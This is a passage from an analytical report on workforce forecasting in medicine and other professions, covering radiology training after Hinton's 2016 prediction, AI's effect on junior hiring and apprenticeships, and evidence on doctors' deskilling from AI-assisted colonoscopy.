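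Anesthesiology also recruited abroad. Foreign citizens from foreign medical schools made up 40% of the people who matched in 1996, but only 4% in 2002, after American graduates had returned. They kept training departments running, but some had temporary visas and had to leave after training, so not all of them added to the long-term supply. Schubert and colleagues allowed for this loss in their 2001 estimate. Recruiting abroad may be less dependable now. NRMP reports that 54.4% of foreign-born graduates of foreign schools who needed a visa found a first-year place in 2026, the lowest share in five years. Among those who did not need a visa, the share was 67.9%, a five-year high.

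Other staff can also cover part of the work. In 2010 the United States had about 39,000 nurse anesthetists and students, almost as many as its 40,000 anesthesiologists. Daugherty and colleagues expected a shortage of 4,479 anesthesiologists by 2020 but a surplus of 7,970 nurse anesthetists. At the time, most states required nurse anesthetists to work under a physician, so they could not replace anesthesiologists completely.

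In petroleum engineering, employers could hire people with degrees in mechanical or chemical engineering, and universities could expand without waiting for government money. Employment grew from about 20,000 in 2003 to 35,000 in 2013, and the four department heads who answered a 2015 survey said they had no difficulty recruiting students. Because entry was open, the shortage ended quickly, but student numbers also kept growing until the oil price fell. Three of the four heads thought American universities had expanded too far.

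A mistaken forecast of a shortage mainly hurts the people who train for jobs that never appear. Petroleum engineers had spent only four years on their degrees and could look for other engineering work. A scientist who had spent six more years on a doctorate had more to lose, and a radiologist or anesthesiologist who could not find work would have lost even more. A mistaken forecast of a glut mainly hurts patients and employers, and the damage may not appear until several small classes have graduated.

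### Did the forecasts cause the response?

Most of the decline in American medical graduates choosing anesthesiology came too early for the best-known warnings to have caused it. Their number fell from 950 in 1991 to 410 in 1995, and then to 170 in 1996. The *Wall Street Journal* article appeared in March 1995, the month of that year's Match, so it could have influenced only the last part of the decline. Abt's report could have affected some of the 1995 applicants, but in May 1994 Grogono had already written about a decline.

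Managed care probably explains both the forecast and much of the students' reaction. It gave Abt reason to expect less work for anesthesiologists, and students could read about managed care without seeing Abt's report. Grogono thinks that recruitment would have fallen significantly anyway, but that the report made the fall deeper and longer. The American Society of Anesthesiologists instead blamed the unusually large class that finished training in 1995, when some graduates could not find the excellent jobs that earlier graduates had taken for granted.

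The evidence that a forecast changed students' minds is better in emergency medicine. Applications had risen almost every year since 2001, then fell by 17.5% in the first Match after the forecast of August 2021. Medical students told Murphy's association that some of them had avoided the specialty because they feared a crowded job market, especially those who had large debts or needed to work in a particular region. They also said that deans and advisers had cited the forecast when warning them against the specialty. These reports came from the association's members rather than a representative survey, so they show that the forecast influenced some students but not how many.

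Other causes could have produced a similar fall. COVID-19 kept students out of emergency departments, where they might have found mentors. Students who did get in saw exhausted staff and patients waiting hours for a bed. Public admiration for frontline workers may also have pushed applications unusually high in 2021, which would make the later drop look larger. By 2025 the number of applicants had passed its 2021 peak, although Marco and colleagues' forecast still stood. But 22% fewer final-year MD students matched than in 2021. If the forecast had a lasting effect, it was probably on these students, who have the widest choice of specialties.

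Petroleum engineering shows that a forecast of decline may do little to deter students when pay is attractive. From 2002 until its 2008 edition, the US government's *Occupational Outlook Handbook* predicted that employment of petroleum engineers would decline. Over roughly the same period, the number of degrees doubled. The handbook did not predict growth of 26% until its 2014–15 edition, just before the oil price collapsed, and the next edition cut the forecast to 10%. Students who had waited for the official forecast to improve would have started their degrees as the jobs were disappearing.

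## What happened after the advice to stop training radiologists?

Radiologists received a more drastic warning than petroleum engineers did. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose neural network research helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better than people within five years, or ten at most, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). In 2026, ten years later, American hospitals still can't hire enough radiologists.

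The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on much outside Hinton's field. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI in future. This narrower prediction doesn't support the advice, because a profession that loses one of its tasks may still need new members.

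Some radiology departments had their own doubts about training so many people. A year before Hinton spoke, Segovis, Jha and Lall (2015) published an article titled *Radiology Residency Spots Should Be Drastically and Immediately Reduced*. American students' interest in the specialty had been falling since 2009, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. *The U.S. Radiologist Workforce* (2025) describes how radiologists have worried about a surplus in their specialty whenever jobs were scarce, and later about a shortage.

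### Did the warning put students off?

In March 2018, Gong, Nugent and colleagues surveyed students at all 17 Canadian medical schools for *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (2019). Of the 322 who replied, 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, and 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. Anxiety about AI led one in six of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first to stop considering it.

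Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* reports that Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee found almost the same effect in the United States in early 2020. Of 463 students, 21.4% would have ranked radiology first without the influence of AI, but 17.7% ranked it first when AI was taken into account, a drop from about 99 students to 82. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology* reports that in a British survey of nearly 500 students, about half said the threat of AI made them less likely to consider radiology.

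Students in the American sample were far more interested in radiology than students in general. Only about 4% of all residency applicants applied to diagnostic radiology in 2025. The one-in-six figure therefore comes from a small group with a strong interest in radiology, who had to guess what they would have chosen if AI did not exist.

Futela, Malhotra and colleagues found in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* that competition for American radiology places increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after Hinton's remark. The number of applicants rose by 9.4% between 2020 and 2025. Fear of AI may still have deterred some students, as the surveys suggested, because the specialty was recovering from a slump and might have recovered further without it. In Canada's residency match, the share of applicants who put radiology first fell from 4.5% in 2010 to 3.1%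 in 2020. Workloads rose and fees fell in those years too, so AI may explain only part of the decline.

Losing some applicants does not reduce the number of radiologists as long as applicants still outnumber places. The surplus of applicants is now shrinking in the United States. The table combines applicant counts by Francis Deng, a radiologist who studies the Match, with figures from AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site. Deng's counts come from Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025).

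| Match | Applicants | Places | Filled | Filled per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,014 | 1,356 | 1,354 | 67 |
| 2024 | 1,880 | 1,379 | 1,372 | 73 |
| 2025 | 1,759 | 1,451 | 1,425 | 81 |
| 2026 | 1,741 | 1,515 | 1,475 | 85 |

If AI had deterred a further sixth of the applicants in 2023, about 1,680 people would still have competed for 1,356 places. In 2026, losing a further sixth would have left about 1,450 people for 1,515 places. Hospitals could probably fill the remaining places with doctors who had failed to match elsewhere, as emergency departments did in 2023.

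Deng suspects that uncertainty about AI discouraged some students, and that the fierce competition of 2023 drove away people who wanted radiology only as a second choice. If competition were the main reason, applicants should have started to return once places became easier to get, but their number fell by another 1% in 2026. However, applications to all specialties fell by 6% that year, according to APDR, which represents the directors of radiology training programmes, so the decline in radiology is weak evidence of AI's effect. A newer survey of 401 Canadian students and residents gives more direct evidence. Among those interested in radiology, 33% said AI discouraged them and 13% said it encouraged them, according to the imaging software company RT Medical.

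### How many training places are there?

AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that Malhotra and colleagues counted 1,090 American radiology residency places in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025, an increase of 33%. Other published totals for 2025 include 1,208, 1,412 and 1,451. The totals differ because radiology has several kinds of place. Most programmes take people from the second year, after the clinical year, but some take them for both the clinical year and the radiology years. A few places are only for doctors who have already done some residency training.

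| Places in 2025 | Diagnostic | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| From the first year | 151 | 52 |
| From the second year | 1,057 | 150 |
| For doctors with earlier training | 28 | 11 |
| Total | 1,236 | 213 |

Interventional radiologists use imaging to guide procedures such as unblocking an artery. The two totals add up to Malhotra's 1,449. Adding two places that combine radiology with nuclear medicine gives 1,451, and excluding the 39 places for doctors with earlier training leaves 1,412. The figure of 1,208 covers only the first two kinds of diagnostic place.

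Counting every kind of place, 1,354 people matched into radiology in 2023, 25% more than the 1,084 that the American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin reports for 2010. The Bulletin's own figures for 2023 are 1,006 in diagnostic and 123 in interventional radiology, a rise of only 4%, but these are the same as the numbers for second-year places alone. Radiology has still grown more slowly than medicine as a whole. Its places increased by 66% between 2002 and 2025, while those in all specialties increased by 89%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (2026).

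### More radiologists, but even more scans

The number of practising radiologists grew 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022. The population grew too, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Malhotra says almost none of the growth in training has reached patients. But anyone who started residency after 2017 was still training in 2022, so the places added since then could not have affected the count. The 359 places added between 2010 and 2025 equal less than 1% of the number of practising radiologists, so even when all of them produce graduates, the total will rise slowly.

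Demand has grown faster. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 jobs for radiologists, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The writer Deena Mousa, quoted by Gans, gives a lower average of $520,000, which is still 48% above the 2015 figure.

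The Neiman Institute, the American College of Radiology's research arm, expects the shortage to last. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that the number of radiologists treating Medicare patients will grow from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055, a 26% increase, if training places stay at their 2024 level. If places keep growing, the number will reach 52,591, a 40% increase. In the institute's matching forecast of demand, described in AuntMinnie's *HPI*, the number of scans rises by 17 to 27%, depending on the type, if people of each age keep using as much imaging as now. If recent trends in use continue until 2030, the change by 2055 ranges from a 6% fall to a 45% rise.

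Ben White, a radiologist in Texas, called such thirty-year projections "a fool's errand", according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*. Christensen accepted that nobody knows what AI will do, but defended estimating the effects of retirement and training places, which are easier to predict. That is reasonable for supply, but whether the shortage lasts depends just as much on demand, which forecasters of the physician workforce have repeatedly misjudged.

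Researchers also disagree about how much of the shortage departures explain. The Neiman Institute found that yearly attrition among American radiologists rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology. But Andrew Rosenkrantz and Ryan Cummings of NYU Langone Health concluded that attrition was not a main cause, as AuntMinnie's *Attrition isn’t to blame for radiologist shortage in U.S* reports. They followed 23,496 radiologists who had practised throughout 2015–19 and found that 13.2% had stopped practising by 2024, compared with 16.4% of all healthcare providers in the data and 26.6% of emergency physicians.

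The two findings are compatible. A loss of 13.2% over about five years is 2.8% a year, close to the Neiman Institute's figure. Radiologists leave less often than other doctors but more often than they used to, and the increase matters more for the shortage. Among 38,300 radiologists, a rise from 1.1% to 2.5% means about 540 more departures a year, which would offset more than a third of the 1,449 training places. Attrition therefore probably made the shortage substantially worse, though rising demand did too. Rosenkrantz and Cummings found that the average radiologist's workload grew by 14% between 2015 and 2019, the largest increase in any group they studied.

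### What if hospitals had taken the advice?

American hospitals kept adding radiology residency places after 2016. If they had admitted no new residents from 2017, the first missing class would have qualified in 2022, because training takes five years after medical school, and five classes would be missing by the end of 2026. APDR's figures for diagnostic radiology suggest classes of about 1,150. The United States would therefore have about 5,750 fewer radiologists, or 15% of the roughly 38,300 who practised in 2022. At the 2022 population, there would be 9.8 radiologists per 100,000 people instead of 11.5.

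| End of year | Missing classes | Missing radiologists | Share of 38,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 1 | 1,150 | 3% |
| 2026 | 5 | 5,750 | 15% |
| 2031 | 10 | 11,500 | 30% |

Hospitals that recognised the mistake in 2026 and took residents again in 2027 would get no new radiologists until 2032. By then another five classes would be missing. Even if hospitals doubled the usual intake from 2027, they would not make up the loss until 2041, and they would have fewer radiologists to teach the larger classes.

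Hospitals would have noticed the lack of residents before the lack of radiologists, because residents read scans under supervision while they train. There were 5,630 radiology residents in 2024. If intake had stopped in 2017, there would have been no residents left after the summer of 2021.

The calculation assumes that everyone in the missing classes would have finished training and kept practicing in the United States, that hospitals would not have recruited more radiologists from abroad, and that older radiologists would have retired at the same rate. It also leaves out the fellowship year that most trainees add. With that year included, only four classes would be missing by the end of 2026, a loss of 12%. Adding interventional radiology, with classes the size of those in 2022, would raise the five-class loss to about 17%. A shortage this severe might have kept some older radiologists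 at work and led others to quit from overwork. It might also have pushed regulators to let AI read more scans alone.

### Why the work did not disappear

One reason is that software made imaging faster and cheaper, which helped increase the number of scans. Another is that the software could do less than Hinton's remark implied. Mousa explains that most radiology AI looks for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT. A radiologist would need dozens of these programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and would have to know which one to use on each scan. Developers may also need new regulatory approval when they retrain a program.

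Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, according to Mousa. They spend the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching, and checking whether patients need the scans their doctors have ordered. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that when AI takes over one task, doctors spend longer on the others.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a third of the work is a lot. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, the country would need about 12,800 fewer radiologists. The number of scans would have to grow by 50% for the other tasks to make up the difference, and it has grown by only 25% since 2018. A third is also just an average, and some radiologists do little but read. Jeff Chang, who later co-founded Rad AI, spent a decade reading 150 to 200 studies on every night shift. AI could do most of that job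 if it could read scans reliably.

Payment rules protect even those jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for people with low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A hospital that left the final reading to software would save some of the radiologist's salary but lose the fee. It is also unclear who would be liable if software missed a tumour. Insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because a fault in widely used software could harm patients in every hospital that runs it, far more than one careless radiologist could harm.

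### Was Hinton wrong, or early?

The software is becoming less limited. Aidoc's First Read drafts whole radiology reports instead of looking for a single finding. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its chest X-ray version a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but is not approval, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Aidoc has since tested First Read on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialists judged the reports without knowing which ones were written with its help. First Read was still investigational at the end of November, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

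Europe now allows AI to read some scans alone. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certification for software that can close a breast-screening case without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The software may report only the mammograms it classes as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara notes that a system called IDx-DR was diagnosing eye disease in people with diabetes on its own many years ago.

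Software could greatly reduce the number of readings, because European programmes normally have two people read every mammogram and about 97% of the images are normal. Screening 1,000 women therefore takes 2,000 readings. If the software closed 500 cases, the rest would need 500 readings with one radiologist per case, or 1,000 with two. Somebody would still have to audit a sample of the cases that no radiologist had seen.

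Hinton may have been right about where image reading was heading but wrong about how soon. Gans draws a more reassuring lesson, comparing radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. They are thriving in a job that looked especially exposed to AI, which should make us more confident about other jobs.

The comparison is weaker if radiologists have protection that other workers lack. A translator or a junior programmer can't rely on an insurer that refuses to pay unless a licensed person does the final check. Radiologists also thrived while most of their software looked for one thing at a time, so their success is weak evidence of what will happen once AI can write the whole report. Herpfer thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, as long as AI can't do all of a job's tasks. Radiology's experience is therefore most useful for predicting what will happen in other licensed professions,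 and only while AI can do just part of the work.

Even if Hinton was wrong only about the timing, that error matters a great deal for training. A radiologist who started residency in 2017 and skipped the fellowship qualified in 2022. If AI took over the whole job in 2032, that person would have worked for ten years, compared with an average of about 35 for American radiologists. The radiologist would lose most of a career, but patients would have had ten years of care from someone Hinton's advice would have kept out of the profession.

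## Is AI already reducing the number of people who train as experts?

American hospitals kept training radiologists despite Hinton's advice to stop. In other professions, AI could reduce the number of trainees either because fewer people want to train or because employers and universities take on fewer of them. Places become harder to fill if people lose interest, whereas more applicants compete for each job if employers stop hiring beginners. So far there is much better evidence that employers are hiring fewer beginners than that people are avoiding the training.

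### Are people turning away?

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, most of them American, in September and early October 2026. Of the respondents, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

Respondents gave only the direction of the change, not its size. If 70% of them had lowered their estimated chance of staying from 60% to 50% and the rest had kept theirs the same, the number expected to stay would drop by only 7 in every 100. Although the survey was about AI, this question didn't mention it, so some respondents may have been thinking of other worries, such as research funding.

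The three MIT researchers sent the survey through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and describe it as an informal temperature check. Worried mathematicians may have been more likely to answer. But almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so mathematicians may be more worried now.

Everyone in the survey had already started or finished a doctorate, so the answers are about leaving the field rather than entering it. Mathematicians who leave university research can still check AI proofs for another employer, and one respondent was considering a move into AI safety. Several others worried about hiring. One feared that a university would rather spend $2,000 on AI than $40,000 a year on a postdoc. Another thought it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI.

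A fall in applications would be stronger evidence than the doubts people express about training. Applications to train in radiology in the US have fallen, perhaps partly because of AI, but hospitals still fill nearly all their training places.

### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could affect, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

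Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now have about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 they had in 2022). There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

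Other papers often give the decline as 16%, a figure from an earlier version of the study (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). That version adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so the 16% can't be compared directly with the 19%. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

Firms are hiring fewer beginners to replace those who leave, but they are not dismissing more young people. Departures have slowed since 2022, at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Most of the drop in employment is in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks over to AI, while employment has held steady or grown where they mainly use it as an aid.

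Hosseini and Lichtinger used American résumés and job advertisements to compare firms instead of occupations. According to Ide (2026), *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, they found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to firms that did not, while senior employment was unaffected. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and the adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

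Government records show a similar pattern. A US Census Bureau working paper, as described by Silicon Canals, grouped workers by industry and state. The paper estimated that early-career employment in the groups most exposed to AI was 12% lower ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

These studies count young workers in occupations that include receptionists and bank tellers as well as software developers, so many of those counted were never going to become experts. But if a profession did cut its intake by 19%, the number of experts would take years to fall. In the earlier example, it would stay at 1,000 for ten years and fall to about 940 after twenty.

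### Is AI the cause?

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and could have led firms to hire less even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, at firms that had been in the data since 2018. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

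| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to them but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for education reduces the gap the most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have struggled for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But AI may also harm graduates' prospects the most, because it is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap of 8 points could be due to chance.

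Part of the decline also began before ChatGPT. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain, and were roughly complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 or so came later, and the gap was still widening in 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

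The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national trend. It shows a gap of 13 points between 2022 and 2024. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2 points, which could be due to chance. For professional, information and financial firms, the two sources agree closely, with gaps of 23 and 21 points.

Some researchers find little effect or attribute it to something else. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found widespread use of chatbots but little measurable effect on earnings, according to Ide. Base pay has barely changed in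 the American payroll data either, so the Danish finding conflicts less with the American results than it seems to. Johnston and Makridis contradict the American results more directly, finding gains in both jobs and pay for younger workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that those data may be too coarse to isolate the workers most affected.

It is therefore likely that American firms have cut hiring for junior office jobs, but AI's share of the responsibility is still uncertain.

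### Do licences protect training places?

Licensing rules control who may practise a profession, but they don't guarantee that anyone will pay to train beginners. American engineers qualify partly through paid work, so fewer will get a licence if firms hire fewer graduates. Law firms can also hire fewer graduates even if law schools admit as many students as before.

Medical training is better protected because the government pays for part of it. American hospitals offered more places in both radiology and emergency medicine in 2026 than in 2025, so AI has not yet led them to cut training in either specialty, even though radiology is unusually exposed to it. But hospitals pay for some places themselves because residents are cheap labour, and they would have less reason to do so if AI did more of the residents' work.

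The payroll study also finds less damage in fields where licences are common. In education, health and public administration, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 7 points between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, the most exposed young workers in these fields did 25 points better than the least exposed, though about half of that may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Both figures are weak evidence about doctors, because most future doctors aged 22 to 25 are still students. They mainly cover other staff, such as nurses, teachers and office workers.

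### Can training get worse if every beginner has a job?

Beginners often learn by doing work that an expert could give to AI. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) gives the example of a senior scientist who asks a junior colleague to run simulations and interpret the results. The junior colleague learns from failed runs and imperfect data which results to check again. One respondent to the mathematicians' survey wrote a first paper by doing tedious calculations for an older student, and urged supervisors to keep giving students such projects even if AI could do them.

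Ide has built a model in which automation weakens this kind of training even though every beginner still finds work. Beginners in the model do routine tasks beside an expert, absorb that expert's tacit knowledge, and become exactly as skilled. Learning from a better expert raises their later earnings, so they accept lower pay to work for the best ones. But beginners have no savings, so their pay can't fall below zero, and at that point more of them want to work for the best experts than those experts can take. In real professions, the equivalent of zero pay is very long hours for a modest salary, as in medical residencies and investment banks.

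Suppose AI takes over some routine tasks, so each expert needs fewer beginners. The beginners would pay the best experts to keep their places, but they have no money. They also can't borrow it, because a lender can't verify tacit knowledge or repossess it if they don't repay the loan. All they can offer is their work, which AI has made less valuable. The best experts take fewer beginners, and the other beginners go to experts with less to teach.

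In Ide's numerical example, the number of beginners per working expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. With 100 experts and 100 beginners, the best 59 experts employ all the beginners at the old ratio, and the other 41 produce nothing. At the new ratio, the best 59 employ only 71 beginners, and the other 29 work for the experts ranked 60th to 83rd. All 100 beginners still have jobs, so a count of entry-level jobs would show no change.

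The loss grows because each generation teaches the next. The table shows how many of each generation's 100 experts are at least as good as the tenth-best expert was at the start. The last column compares output with and without the extra automation.

| Generation | Without extra automation | With extra automation | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | +68% |
| 1 | 17 | 12 | +41% |
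| 2 | 29 | 14 | +19% |
| 3 | 49 | 17 | about 0% |
| 4 | 84 | 21 | −16% |

Output jumps at first because machines in this example are twice as productive as beginners at the same task, and because more experts can produce. The later losses outweigh these gains only if future income gets enough weight. Ide's figures correspond to ten-year periods and a discount rate of 4% a year. At that rate, automation lowers the total income of all generations. If machines cost nothing, automation would raise that total at discount rates above about 4.6% a year.

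Experts might instead use the time AI saves them to run more projects and employ more beginners, which Ide calls the scale effect. An expert who used to run one project with 1.7 beginners would have to run 1.42 projects with 1.2 beginners each to teach as many people. If supervising a machine takes half as long as supervising a beginner, and an expert's total time on a project is the sum of the time each task takes, the extra automation cuts the time per project by 11%. The expert could then run only 1.13 projects and teach 1.35 beginners in total. Even if the machines needed no supervision, the expert would teach only 1.7 beginners, the same as before, unless automation also made the beginners' remaining tasks quicker to supervise.

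The harm also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Automating work that teaches beginners nothing does not reduce learning, and technology that creates new entry-level tasks gives more beginners access to the best experts.

Employment data can't confirm Ide's mechanism, because they don't show who teaches the beginners who still find jobs. Ide cites press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but calls systematic evidence scarce. Studies of changes other than AI support parts of the model. Young software engineers who worked near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions, and this affected their research productivity for years.

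### When is it still worth taking an apprentice?

In Ide's example every beginner finds a teacher, but experts could also stop taking apprentices. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's review of contracts, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. This income pays for the lawyer's training before a rival can hire the lawyer away. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income.

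Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this problem in *Training in the Age of AI*. In their model, the apprentice can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the expert stretches out the training and profits from the apprentice's work in the meantime. AI makes the apprentice less useful by doing simple tasks, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive, which makes the training more valuable. Rayo calls these opposing effects "a race between the two" (Kellogg Insight, 2026).

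AI's effect on training depends on the value of what a trained worker can produce with AI, divided by the value of what AI can produce alone. If this ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end apprenticeships. For example, if AI alone does work worth $100,000 a year and a trained lawyer using AI does work worth $300,000, the ratio is 3, and training is still at least as profitable as before. If the value of AI's work rises to $150,000 and the lawyer's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2, and training gets shorter.

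A simplified version of the model shows where *e* comes from. Suppose everyone discounts future income at 10% a year, and apprentices can leave at any time and earn what they can produce with their current knowledge. Apprentices with *T* years left will stay only if they can currently produce at most *e*^(−0.1*T*) of a graduate's output. A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of work, but the apprentice has to start with less knowledge. The present value of that work is proportional to *T* × *e*^(−0.1*T*), which is highest when *T* is 10, so the apprentice starts at 1/*e*, or 37%, of a graduate's output.

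In the model, AI that can do less than 37% of a graduate's work on its own therefore changes nothing. If it can do 50%, an apprentice who starts at 37% is no use, so the expert has to teach more at the start, and training lasts only 6.9 years. If it can do 80%, training lasts 2.2 years and the expert gains about half as much as before. The modelled apprentice still learns everything in that time. A real expert probably couldn't pass on ten years of tacit knowledge in two, so the apprentice would either know less or need someone else to pay for the remaining years.

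Both models assume that beginners can get training only in exchange for their work. Medicare's payments to teaching hospitals make residents less dependent on this exchange, as grants do for doctoral students. Software firms and law offices usually have no such support, so the models' predictions are most worth testing there.

Ide reports that Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) model a different kind of loss, in which AI agents replace people's own effort to learn and so erode the stock of public knowledge. This is also theory, but such a loss could affect even trainees whose places are secure. One mathematician told Brandenberger and colleagues about using AI to prove technical lemmas (the smaller results that a longer proof relies on) more often than they would like.

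## Will people trained alongside AI be able to catch its mistakes?

Beginners who keep their training places may still learn less when they work with AI, and a headcount will not show it. If every expert checks the same number of AI outputs, the number of errors they catch is proportional to:

*oversight capacity = number of experts × share of AI errors each one detects*

If a profession's capacity to catch errors is the number of experts multiplied by the share of errors each detects, 1,000 experts who detect 80% of the errors they see have a capacity of 800. If the profession grows to 1,200 experts but they detect only 60%, its capacity falls to 720. Reviewers who detect fewer errors also need larger audit samples to find the same number of faults.

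Deskilling can mean that experts lose a skill they no longer use or that beginners never learn it. Automation bias can also lead people who still have the skill to accept a machine's wrong answer. Researchers have to test people both with and without AI to distinguish the two problems. A doctor who reads scans badly without AI needs more practice. If the doctor reads them well alone but accepts wrong advice from the software, the way they work with it needs to change.

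### Do experienced doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021, comparing colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

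*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews results from 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. If lost skill caused the whole drop, it reduced unaided detection about as much as losing a fifth of the doctors would.

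The true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and something other than lost skill may have caused it. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The mix of men and women can't explain the fall, because the later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* adds that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software on, which was also lower than the rate before it was introduced. Yet in 44 randomised trials, such software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7% on average. Either the Polish doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

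Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms and compared 4,712 patients between 2021 and 2023. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved. *Reply to Henry and East* suggests that these doctors may have learned from the software, though three more years of experience could also explain the improvement.

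*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
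| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the Polish decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it.

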